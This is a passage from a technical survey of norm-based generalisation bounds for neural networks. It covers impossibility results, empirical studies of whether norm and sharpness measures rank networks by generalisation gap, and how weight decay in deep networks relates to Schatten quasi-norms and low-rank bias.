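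In their setting, y = w\*·x plus normal noise of variance σ², and the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean squared length B². Let M be at least the length of w\*. With high probability, every weight vector w of length at most M that fits the training data exactly satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-w\cdot x)^2\big]\le(1+\eta_n)\,\frac{M^2B^2}{n},$$

where η_n shrinks as n^−1/4. Apart from η_n, this is the square of the Rademacher bound MB/√n for linear functions.

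The weights needed to fit noisy labels get longer as n grows, much as the norms did in the MNIST experiment. If the inputs vary in many more than n directions, with no direction dominating, the shortest vector that fits the data has length at most about ‖w\*‖ + σ√n/B. Substituting this for M gives

$$\Big(\sigma+\frac{\|w^*\|B}{\sqrt n}\Big)^2 .$$

When the second term vanishes, the bound tends to σ², the smallest error that any predictor can achieve. The growth of the norm does not weaken the bound, because the division by n cancels it exactly. The bound still guarantees an error of at most about 1.21σ² for a vector 10% longer than the shortest one. The full theorem also allows a few directions of large variance.

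The constant matters here because a bound of even 2σ² would suggest that fitting the noise does real damage. Earlier general results had nearly the same form, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors. The covering proofs for deep networks introduce extra constants and logarithmic factors at almost every step, so they could not show that fitting the noise is harmless there, even if it is. The proof by Koehler and colleagues also relies on normally distributed inputs, and they leave open whether the result holds for other data.

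### Bounds that see only the learned function

Bartlett and Long studied the same shortest-vector predictor and proved a negative result. They considered bounds on the excess error, which is the error above the unavoidable noise, and assumed three things about the bound:

- It depends only on the learned function, n and δ.
- It holds for every distribution of inputs and labels whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution of a fixed scale.
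- It grows by at most a constant factor when the training set grows to at most twice its size.

For any such bound, there are distributions with normally distributed inputs for which the excess error is at most a constant divided by √n with probability at least 1 − δ. For most n, the bound on these distributions still exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

The proof compares two kinds of data. In one, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so no input appears twice, and the predictor does well. In the other, the inputs come from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the training set. Many of these inputs appear in the training set exactly once, and the predictor reproduces their noisy labels. When such an input appears again with fresh noise, the expected squared error is twice the noise variance. These inputs make up a constant share of the distribution,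 so the excess error stays above a positive constant.

If an input appears several times, the predictor fits the average of its labels, so merging the repeats into one example with that average label doesn't change the predictor. Bartlett and Long set up the continuous data so that its samples have the same distribution as the merged samples. The learned functions then also have the same distribution, and so does any bound that depends only on the learned function. Since such a bound must be large for the finite list, it must be large for the continuous data too.

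Koehler and colleagues explain why their result does not conflict with Bartlett and Long's theorem. Their bound uses the fact that the training error is zero, and it limits the total error, so stating it does not require knowing the noise level. It also needs to hold only for normally distributed inputs, which excludes the finite list. The theorem does not directly cover the spectral-norm bounds either, because those use the margins on the training data.

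### No bound is tight for every distribution

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, considered bounds that can use the whole training set as well as the learned function. They showed that no such bound can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. They assumed that some function in the class labels all the data correctly, which strengthens the result because finding such a bound is harder without this assumption.

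Their theorem applies to a class of large VC dimension d and a training set of n ≤ d/2 examples. In this setting, no formula can reliably come within (d − n)/(4d) of the true error, up to a term that vanishes as d grows. At n = d/2, this is 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. The class of all networks with the running example's shape meets the condition, since its VC dimension is at least a constant times PL·ln(P/L) ≈ 1.4 billion, and n = 50,000 requires only d ≥ 100,000.

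The idea of the proof is short. Take d inputs on which the class can produce every labelling, and draw the training examples uniformly from them. Suppose the learned function h fits the training set, and consider two ways in which this could have happened:

- The algorithm favours h and h is the true labelling, so the true error is 0.
- The algorithm picked h at random from the functions that fit, and the true labelling is another of them. At least d − n of the d inputs are not in the training set, and h is wrong on about half of those, so the true error is at least about (d − n)/(2d).

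The formula has the same inputs in both cases, h and the training set, so it returns the same number. In one of the cases, that number is off by at least half the difference, (d − n)/(4d). Gastpar and colleagues show that this happens for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in their setting.

Knowing the algorithm helps only partly. In the second theorem, a setting is overparameterised if no algorithm can learn all the distributions in a given collection from n examples. In such a setting, if an algorithm learns one part of the collection well, and training sets from that part can look like training sets from the rest, then no formula can reliably estimate the algorithm's true error across the whole collection, even with a complete description of the algorithm.

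Parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among a fixed subset of d bits is odd, provide a concrete case. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned one has a true error of either 0 or 50%. Gastpar and colleagues consider algorithms that fit the training data and prefer a particular subspace of parity functions. With at most d − 1 examples, any estimate of such an algorithm's error is, for some distribution, off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 14%. For a version with 11 classes, the estimate is off by at least 45 percentage points with probability above 40%, while guessing at random between the two possible errors would be wrong half the time.

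Gastpar and colleagues say that their first theorem covers spectral-norm and Frobenius-norm bounds, but acknowledge that others may disagree. In the theorem's hard cases, every labelling of the inputs is equally plausible, whereas real labels are far more regular, so the theorem does not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on photographs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised networks state either the distributions on which it should be tight or an assumption about the training algorithm that excludes the hard cases. The norm-based bounds for deep networks come with neither, so correlation studies across trained networks are needed to assess how well they track the generalisation gap on ordinary data.

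## Experiments on whether norm measures predict generalisation, 2017–2026

Most experiments since 2017 have tested whether norm-based bounds rank networks correctly by generalisation gap, usually after dropping constants and logarithms from the bound. The values in the earlier sections show that these bounds are far too large for deep networks to be useful as numbers, but a bound that large can still rank networks correctly. A proof that a bound holds does not guarantee a correct ranking. For example, if two networks have generalisation gaps of 5 and 10 percentage points, bounds of 10⁶ and 10⁸ per cent are true and put them in the right order, while bounds of 10⁸ and 10⁶ per cent are also true but put them in the wrong order.

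### AlexNet on true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues published favourable evidence alongside their 2017 theorem. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. Both runs used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and no weight decay or batch normalisation. The product of the spectral norms rose with the generalisation gap during training and was higher for random labels. The Euclidean norm of all the weights did not follow the gap.

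The generalisation gap eventually levelled off while the product of spectral norms kept growing. The margins also grew, and the product divided by the margin, as in the theorem, decreased.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) plotted each training example's margin divided by R_A·B/√n, where R_A is the spectral complexity. This normalised margin is the reciprocal of the leading term in their generalisation bound, with the bound's margin parameter γ set to that example's margin, so larger values mean a smaller bound. Before normalisation, true and random labels gave similar distributions of margins. Afterwards, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. MNIST, an easy dataset, had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10, but with random labels its margins were slightly smaller than CIFAR-10's. The distributions settled during training even though the weights kept growing, and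 weight decay made no visible difference.

The ordering is imprecise in places. CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, ranked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although a network can learn to generalise from CIFAR-100's labels and not from random ones.

These experiments show that the leading term, unlike a count of the weights, varies with the difficulty of the data. But they use a single architecture and almost always the same training recipe. Choosing between two networks for the same dataset requires knowing whether the term also changes correctly when the network or its training changes.

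### Scoring a ranking

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 while varying seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They used three values for each, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They ran this grid five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN, training more than 10,000 networks in total.

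Each run stopped when its training loss reached 0.01. If the runs had instead stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data, their training losses would have been very different, and the loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. Since almost all the networks had training accuracy above 99%, differences in the gap are almost entirely differences in test error.

To score a complexity measure, they used Kendall's rank correlation:

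$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs of networks in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A pair is in the right order if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking scores −1, and a random ranking scores about 0. With 2,187 networks there are about 2.4 million pairs.

A measure can have a high τ by tracking only one hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that ranks networks by depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would score τ = 0.362 on their networks without predicting the effect of the other six hyperparameters.

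Their second score, Ψ, corrects for this. They sorted the networks into groups of three that differ in only one hyperparameter and computed τ within each group. For each hyperparameter i there are up to 3⁶ = 729 such groups, and ψᵢ is their average τ. The final score is the average over the hyperparameters:

$$\Psi=\frac17\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i .$$

The measure that knows only the depth has Ψ = 0.11.

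### Path norm and sharpness

Two of the measures that scored well in this study are not norms of individual layers. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, adds up these products over all paths, and takes the square root. The same value results from squaring every weight, feeding in a vector of ones, adding up the outputs and taking the square root.

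In the earlier two-layer network with weight matrices diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10), two paths have nonzero weights, and each contributes 100 to the squared path norm. The path norm is √200 ≈ 14, while the product of the spectral norms is 100. The path norm is smaller because it multiplies a large weight only by the weights it feeds into. It also stays the same if we multiply the weights entering a hidden unit by a positive number and divide the weights leaving it by the same number, a rescaling that does not change a ReLU network's output.

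Sharpness measures how easily a change to the weights worsens the fit to the training data. Jiang and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation size at which training error stays at or below 10%, even in the most harmful direction they could find. A perturbation of fixed size flips the signs of many small weights, so the magnitude-aware version limits each weight's change to a proportion of its size. The measure is the reciprocal of the largest proportion that keeps training error within the 10% limit. If that proportion is 1%, the magnitude-aware sharpness is 100.

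### The spectral bound ranks networks backwards

The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the last row shows the result of ranking networks by the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or two percentage points.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth only | Dropout only | Learning rate only | Width only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound of 2017 | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.665 | −0.240 |
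| Frobenius distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.833 | −0.718 | −0.166 |
| Euclidean norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.516 | 0.174 | −0.170 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.049 | 0.178 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.762 | 0.269 |
| True gap with noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.657 | 0.536 | 0.360 |

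A τ of −0.537 means that the spectral bound put about 77% of all pairs in the wrong order. Its score was negative for each of the seven hyperparameters. The version in the table uses zero as the reference matrix, which did better than using the initial weights. Jiang and colleagues also tried the separate factors of the bound as measures, but this did not improve the results.

The spectral bound scored worst along depth, at −0.908, practically the same as the number of weights. Deeper networks in this collection nearly always had smaller generalisation gaps, but the bound multiplies in one more norm and adds one more term for each extra layer.

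More dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap, but the norms increased. Distance from the initial weights predicted the gap less well than the norm of the weights themselves, which is a problem for bounds that measure distance from a reference. Jiang and colleagues checked whether weight decay was the cause, since it pulls weights towards zero and away from their initial values. Among networks trained without weight decay, larger distances still tended to go with smaller gaps.

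The path norm has a τ close to that of the measure that uses only the depth, but its Ψ is almost three times as high because its score is positive for all seven hyperparameters. Magnitude-aware sharpness did best, with a Ψ slightly above that of the true generalisation gap with added noise.

Sharpness measures tolerance to noise, which the 2017 PAC-Bayes bound also depends on. The bound's proof uses the spectral norms to estimate this tolerance in the worst case. The measured tolerance ranked networks fairly well, whereas the spectral bound ranked them backwards, so the worst-case estimate seems more at fault than the idea that tolerance to noise matters. However, sharpness alone gives no guarantee about the error rate.

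### Why the spectral bound was still informative

Jiang and colleagues also looked for evidence of a causal link between the measure and the gap, since a change in depth, for example, might alter both without any direct link between them. For each pair of networks, they recorded which had the larger measure and which had the larger gap, then computed the mutual information between these two outcomes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They did this separately for each setting of up to two hyperparameters, so that neither hyperparameter could create the association by itself. They scaled the result to run from 0 to 1 and kept the lowest value over all choices of which hyperparameters to hold fixed.

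In the main comparison, the spectral bound scored 0.036, the highest of the norm measures, compared with 0.024 for the path norm and 0.013 for the Frobenius distance. Magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.054.

A measure that puts 77% of pairs in the wrong order has the same mutual information as one that puts 77% in the right order, because its predictions can be reversed. Most of the spectral bound's information also came from depth. Its score was at least 0.20 when any other single hyperparameter was held fixed, but fell to 0.08 when depth was held fixed.

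The reversal doesn't make the bound an explanation of generalisation. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee when the value is smaller, and nothing in the proof suggests that a larger value should mean a smaller generalisation gap.

### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory claiming to explain generalisation should hold in every setting within its scope, and that a good average across settings can hide complete failures.

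"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (Dziugaite et al., 2020) reports experiments on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with various learning rates, widths, depths and training set sizes. Each environment is a pair of settings that differ in one respect, such as depth 2 against depth 3. Each setting has ten networks trained with different random seeds, so each environment gives 100 pairs of networks to compare. The sign error is the share of these pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose generalisation gaps clearly differ. The robust sign error is the highest sign error in any environment.

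The average sign error equals (1 − Ψ)/2 when it and Ψ are computed over the same comparisons. The spectral bound's Ψ of −0.434 in the earlier study would correspond to an average sign error of 72%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures in about 1.6 million comparisons. For every measure there was at least one environment in which it put all the pairs in the wrong order. The picture differed between hyperparameters:

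- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. The product of Frobenius norms sometimes rose, mainly for shallow and narrow networks (depth 2 and width 8, for example), a smaller-scale version of the growth that Nagarajan and Kolter had found.
- **Depth.** Most measures failed in most environments. A measure based on tolerance to magnitude-aware noise did well when depth changed from 3 to 4, but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
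- **Width.** Every measure had a robust sign error close to 100%. Width barely affected the gap, so only 328 of 4,000 width environments had differences larger than the sampling noise.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The last result conflicts with the 2019 study, in which the spectral bound and the Frobenius distance scored about −0.7 for the learning rate. The two studies used different ranges of hyperparameters, and most of the networks in the 2019 study used dropout, while those in the 2020 study did not. In both studies, the path norm does well on average and the spectral measures do badly. On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in about 90% of the environments.

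Dziugaite and colleagues used a linear classifier to show why such results depend on the setting. A support vector machine finds the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. For inputs of length at most ρ, a standard bound on its error rate is proportional to ρ‖w‖/n. The formula can predict the error well across many datasets, because harder data require a longer vector. But if we halve w after training, the formula's value halves while every prediction stays the same. The theorem no longer supports this smaller value, because the margins have halved too. The norm depends on both the data and the training rule, and it predicts error well only as long as the link between them stays the same.

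### Equal test error, very different norms

Changing the optimiser or its learning rate breaks this link. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis trained a 50-layer residual network on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude over the same range. Test error barely differed between the three setups.

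As the training set grew, the spectral-norm distance from the initial weights fell steadily with SGD, but with Adam it fell and then rose. In linear regression, which norms grow with the amount of data depends on the norm that training minimises, and Zhang and Louis suspect the same is true of these networks.

Tests with corrupted labels complicate the favourable AlexNet result, which came from a single learning rate. As a growing share of the training labels was changed at random, the path norm fell with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1. Testing only one of these rates would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only the other.

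When the pixels of MNIST images were shuffled so that the training data carried no usable signal, the test error of a 50-layer network trained with SGD rose from 2.2% to 46%, while its path norm fell from about 3,000 to 117. Training with Adam on the original images gave a path norm of only 0.17 and a test error of 1.6%.

### A score for instability

To compare measures, Zhang and Louis took pairs of networks whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point and computed how much a measure C differs between them:

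$$\text{instability}(C)=\operatorname{median}\,\big|\ln C(\text{network 1})-\ln C(\text{network 2})\big| .$$

A score of 0 means that the measure is the same for both networks in a typical pair, and 0.69 means that it typically differs by a factor of 2. The experiments covered three architectures trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds, and the median was taken over the six combinations of architecture and dataset.

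| Measure | Instability | Typical factor between networks with nearly equal test error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes measure with magnitude-aware noise | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| Ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Frobenius distance from initial weights | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 46.1 | 10²⁰ |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | 3 × 10²⁸ |

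Variation between random seeds explains little of this. When only networks with different hyperparameters were compared and the variation between seeds was subtracted, the product of spectral norms scored 73.8 and the product of Frobenius norms scored 55.4.

Multiplying the norms of many layers causes most of the instability. On CIFAR-10, the score for the product of spectral norms was 3.6 for Network-in-Network, a fairly shallow convolutional network, 53.8 for a 50-layer residual network and 161.8 for a 121-layer DenseNet. The sum of the spectral norms typically varied by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.5 for the same networks. The 50-layer network's score corresponds to a factor of about 10²³ in the product, which a factor of about 3 per layer is enough to explain.

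The ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms, which is closely related to the stable rank in the second factor of the PAC-Bayes bound, is much more stable. The large variation in the spectral bounds therefore comes mostly from the scale of each matrix, not its shape. A measure must be stable to predict generalisation, but stability is not enough, since the number of weights is perfectly stable and still ranks networks of different depths in reverse order of how well they generalise.

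### Inflating the norms without changing the network

Zhang and Louis also proved that one can change a network's norms without changing its function. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each layer's values to a standard size. In a fully scale-invariant network, multiplying all the weights by any c > 0 leaves every output unchanged.

If two networks compute the same function but one has weights c times as large, each update of the larger one must be c times as long for the two to keep matching during training. Its gradient is c times as small, because the same absolute change has less effect on larger weights, so its learning rate must be c² times as large. Raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay to match can therefore make the weights grow by an extra constant factor at every step while the network computes the same function as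 in an ordinary run.

If the weights grow by an extra 0.01% per step, they are about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps. If ten layers grow like this, the product of their spectral norms is about 10⁴³ times as large. In an experiment with a normalised, fully connected network on MNIST, path norms and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error hardly changed.

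The result counts against using the product of norms to measure the complexity of networks with normalisation layers. It does not contradict the 2017 theorems, which assume ReLU layers without normalisation, where the margins grow along with the weights. The 50-layer and 121-layer networks in the instability tests have normalisation layers, so part of their very large scores may reflect a weight scale that does not affect predictions.

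### Bounds that are tight or stable for the wrong reason

A small bound can also fail to explain why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis examined how the two parts of Lotfi and colleagues' compression bounds change with the amount of data. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, as the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose until it followed the test error, while the description length, which measures complexity in these bounds, stayed almost flat.

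A standard PAC-Bayes measure had nearly the same learning curves for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder.

They contrast these measures with a bound that ignores the trained weights. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights classifies all n training examples correctly. For a classifier drawn at random from those that fit the data, with probabilities set by the random weights, the error rate satisfies, with high probability and up to small terms,

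$$-\ln(1-\text{error})\lesssim\frac{\ln(1/P)}{n} .$$

For two classes and random labels, P is roughly 2⁻ⁿ, and the formula correctly gives an error rate of 50%. For a fully connected network and 10,000 MNIST images, the bound was 14.2% and the test error about 3.3%. Shuffling the pixels to destroy the signal raised the bound to 53.2% and the test error to about 50%.

This bound ranks datasets by difficulty, but it cannot distinguish between optimisers or learning rates, because P depends only on the architecture and the data. Zhang and Louis estimate P by treating a very wide network as a Gaussian process. Critics can therefore argue that the bound is stable because it leaves out how finite-width networks learn. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this limitation and use the bound as a point of comparison.

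Zhang and Louis also respond to a defence of the weight-based measures, which is that optimisers affect generalisation, so a good measure should respond to them. They accept this when the learned function changes, and object only to large swings when test error and predictions stay practically the same. Their instability score, however, matches networks only on test error. Two networks that each misclassify 8% of images may misclassify different images, so a measure could legitimately differ between them. A difference of 10²⁸ is much harder to defend, since a complexity measure is meant to rise with the generalisation gap and the gaps are nearly equal.

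The tests also included the changes that defenders say have repaired the simple measures, namely dividing by the margin and measuring from the initial weights. Dividing the products by the margin left the instability scores almost unchanged, and the distance from the initial weights was less stable than the plain norm of the weights.

### A 2026 benchmark with corrupted images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the ranking tests on CIFAR-10 and added corrupted test images, for example with added noise, that the networks had not trained on in any form. They trained a three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer residual network and Network-in-Network for 100 passes each through the data.

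On ordinary test images, the product of spectral norms had an average Ψ of −0.060, and the Frobenius distance from the initial weights had −0.130. On corrupted images, the scores were −0.077 and 0.001. These scores are much closer to zero than the 2019 scores, but the measures are no more useful for choosing a network. The table gives the average Ψ for whole families of measures.

| Architecture | Norms and margins, clean images | Norms and margins, corrupted images | Sharpness, clean images | Sharpness, corrupted images |
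|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | −0.055 | 0.002 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| 32-layer residual network | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.126 | 0.101 |
| Network-in-Network | −0.048 | −0.037 | −0.016 | 0.172 |

The small averages again combine larger effects of opposite sign. When only weight decay varied, the product of spectral norms scored 0.293 on clean images, so it ranked the networks fairly well, but it scored −0.178 on corrupted images. When only the learning rate varied, it scored about −0.18 on both clean and corrupted images. What the benchmark calls the path norm is a sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms, so the benchmark does not test the actual path norm.

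Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 collections, aiming for the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered images. They scored each choice from 0 for the best network in the collection to 1 for the worst. A magnitude-aware sharpness measure scored 0.132, choosing the network with the highest accuracy on held-out clean images scored 0.178, and choosing at random scored 0.394. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlapped.

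## Which norms training controls: weight decay, depth and the Muon optimiser

The norms in these experiments depended heavily on the optimiser and its settings, some of which keep particular norms small by design. Weight decay adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the training loss. In a deep network without activation functions, this amounts to penalising a Schatten quasi-norm of the single matrix that the network computes, with an exponent p that falls as the network gets deeper. That link brought quasi-norms with p below 1 back into the study of generalisation, after years in which they served mainly as substitutes for the rank in matrix recovery. Muon, an optimiser that has become popular for training language models, instead limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix when used with weight decay.

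### Weight decay in a linear network

Without activation functions, a network of depth L computes x ↦ Ax, where A is the product B_L⋯B₁ of its weight matrices. Many sets of factors give the same A, since doubling one factor and halving another changes nothing. Weight decay favours the set with the smallest total squared Frobenius norm. Ledent and colleagues motivate their bounds with a theorem that gives this minimum exactly:

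$$\min_{B_L\cdots B_1=A}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|B_\ell\|_F^2 \;=\; L\sum_i \sigma_i(A)^{2/L}.$$

The sum on the right is the (2/L)-th power of the Schatten quasi-norm with p = 2/L. The hidden layers must be at least as wide as the smaller dimension of A, because narrower layers could not produce every matrix of A's size.

The proof has two halves. One shows that no set of factors can do better, using a version of Hölder's inequality for Schatten norms. If 1/p₁ + … + 1/p_L = 1/r, then

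$$\|B_L\cdots B_1\|_{r}\le\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|B_\ell\|_{p_\ell}.$$

Setting every p_ℓ to 2 makes r equal to 2/L. Raising both sides to the power 2/L gives

$$\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{2/L}\le\Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|B_\ell\|_F^2\Big)^{1/L}\le\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|B_\ell\|_F^2 ,$$

where the last step holds because a geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean. The other half constructs factors that reach the minimum. Write A = UΣVᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. Let every factor contain Σ^{1/L}, and attach Vᵀ to the first factor and U to the last. The product is A, and each factor has squared Frobenius norm Σσᵢ^{2/L}.

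For A = diag(16, 1) and L = 4, the factors that minimise the weight-decay penalty, the sum of squared Frobenius norms, are four copies of diag(2, 1), since 2⁴ = 16. Each has squared Frobenius norm 5, so the penalty is 20. Using A itself as one factor and the identity for the other three would give 257 + 6 = 263. A rank-1 matrix with the same Frobenius norm as A has a single singular value of √257 ≈ 16.03, and its minimum penalty is 4 × √16.03 ≈ 16. With four layers, the minimum penalty is therefore about 25% higher for A than for a rank-1 matrix with the same Frobenius norm.

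*Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff et al., 2022) extends the theorem to linear convolutional networks whose filters are as large as the image. A Fourier transform turns such a network into a set of matrix products, one for each spatial frequency, and weight decay penalises the sum of the (2/L)-th powers of the singular values at every frequency. The penalty should therefore make a network rely on the frequencies that are strong in its training images, and this effect should grow with depth and with the strength of weight decay. The paper reports this pattern in ordinary, nonlinear convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

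### How the preference for low rank grows with depth

The table gives the cost per layer, Σσᵢ^{2/L}, of three matrices with the same Frobenius norm.

| Depth L | Exponent 2/L | Singular values 16.03 and 0 | 16 and 1 | 11.3 and 11.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 257 | 257 | 257 |
| 2 | 1 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 22.7 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 1.74 | 2.74 | 3.25 |
| 100 | 1/50 | 1.06 | 2.06 | 2.10 |

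In a deep linear network, the smallest weight-decay penalty that can produce a given end-to-end matrix depends on the depth. With one layer, the penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, so weight decay does not favour low-rank matrices over high-rank ones with the same Frobenius norm. With two layers it is proportional to the nuclear norm, and with more than two it is no longer convex in the matrix. At 100 layers the sizes of the nonzero singular values hardly matter, and the penalty is roughly proportional to the rank.

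Depth increases the weight-decay penalty on directions with small singular values. A singular value of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the per-layer penalty at depth 1 but 0.4 at depth 10. In a deep network, weight decay therefore favours removing a direction entirely unless it reduces the training loss enough to offset the penalty.

The theorem describes the product A, whereas generalisation bounds measure the individual weight matrices. At the minimum, each factor has the singular values σᵢ^{1/L}, so if A has low rank, every layer does too. But a singular value that is small in A can be much larger in the layers. In a ten-layer network, 0.0001 in A corresponds to about 0.4 in every factor. The theorem is therefore a good reason to study bounds in Schatten quasi-norms, but it does not guarantee that the layers of a trained network have small quasi-norms.

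Training may take a long time to reach the minimum of the penalised loss. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, use this delay to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. For deep linear networks, they prove that the training loss falls to ε in a time proportional to ln(1/ε), while the Schatten penalty approaches its final value only at a polynomial rate. Both results need assumptions about late training, for example that the margins keep growing. The argument carries over to a ReLU network only while the same units stay active on each training example. Tan and colleagues do not claim that low rank is the only cause of grokking.

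### Networks with activation functions

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, asked what replaces the rank of A when the network is nonlinear. The representation cost R(f) of a function f is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of depth L can compute f. Jacot compared it with two ways to define the rank of a nonlinear function:

- The Jacobian rank is the largest rank that the function's matrix of derivatives has at any input.
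- The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which f can be split into two steps with only k numbers passing between them.

For a linear function, the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank both equal the ordinary rank. In general, the Jacobian rank can be smaller than the bottleneck rank but never larger. For example, a function that slides every point of a square picture frame onto the frame's inner edge has Jacobian rank 1, because its output moves only along that edge. Its bottleneck rank is 2, because the edge is a closed loop and no single continuous coordinate can take a different value at every point of a loop.

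Jacot proved that

$$\text{Jacobian rank of }f\;\le\;\lim_{L\to\infty}\frac{R(f)}{L}\;\le\;\text{bottleneck rank of }f .$$

The result holds for fully connected networks with ReLU-like activations and wide enough layers, on a bounded set of inputs, for functions made of finitely many linear pieces. Jacot conjectures that the limit equals the bottleneck rank.

The lower bound follows from the linear theorem. Near a given input, a ReLU network is linear, because each ReLU either passes its value on or replaces it by zero. Replacing rows of a weight matrix by zeros cannot increase its Frobenius norm, so the sum of the (2/L)-th powers of the Jacobian's singular values is at most R(f)/L. As L grows, this sum tends to the Jacobian's rank. For the upper bound, we build a network that computes the first step, carries the k numbers through a long chain of identity layers, and then computes the second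 step. Each identity layer has squared Frobenius norm k, and in a very deep network these layers account for nearly all of the total squared norm.

Too much depth, however, makes the preference for low rank harmful. A linear map of too low a rank usually cannot fit the data, but a nonlinear function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set, for example by first projecting the inputs onto a line, as in the 2016 construction by Zhang and colleagues. Jacot used this to show that at the minimum of the penalised loss, R/L is at most 1 + C_N/L, where C_N depends on the N training examples. In a very deep network, the learned function is therefore close to rank 1, whatever the true rank k.

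When k is above 1, C_N grows without limit as data are added. Jacot also proved a bound of k + C/L, where C does not depend on N. If C_N = 1,000, C = 100 and k = 2, the rank-1 bound is smaller only when the network has more than 900 layers. This suggests that the network finds the true rank over a range of intermediate depths, and that this range widens with more data.

*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) extends the two rank bounds to infinitely deep residual networks, in the limit of vanishing regularisation. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, study ReLU networks of finite depth. They divide the sum of squared weights by L and leave the biases unpenalised. Two properties of this cost carry over from the linear case. Multiplying a function by α multiplies its cost by |α|^{2/L}, because we can spread the factor evenly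 over the layers. The cost of a sum is at most the sum of the costs, because two networks can run side by side and add their outputs.

The cost behaves like the p-th power of a quasi-norm, and for more than two layers its unit ball is not convex if the network has at least two inputs and two outputs. For example, the functions (ReLU(x₁), 0) and (0, ReLU(x₂)) each have cost 1, with a single weight of 1 in every layer. Where both inputs are positive, the Jacobian of their average is diag(1/2, 1/2), so by a lemma of Ongie and Parhi the average has cost at least 2^{1−2/L}, which is 1.41 at depth 4. The unit ball therefore contains both functions but not their average, as with the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1).

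It is unknown whether any true norm is equivalent to this quasi-norm, meaning within constant factors of it. Ongie and Parhi's results describe what explicit weight decay favours when training reaches the minimum, and they do not analyse any optimiser. In practice the strength of the decay also matters. An experiment in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) compared networks trained on one regression dataset with weight decay of 0, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. Only the strongest setting aligned the features with the weights, an alignment that the theory associates with low-rank weight matrices.

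### Gradient descent without weight decay

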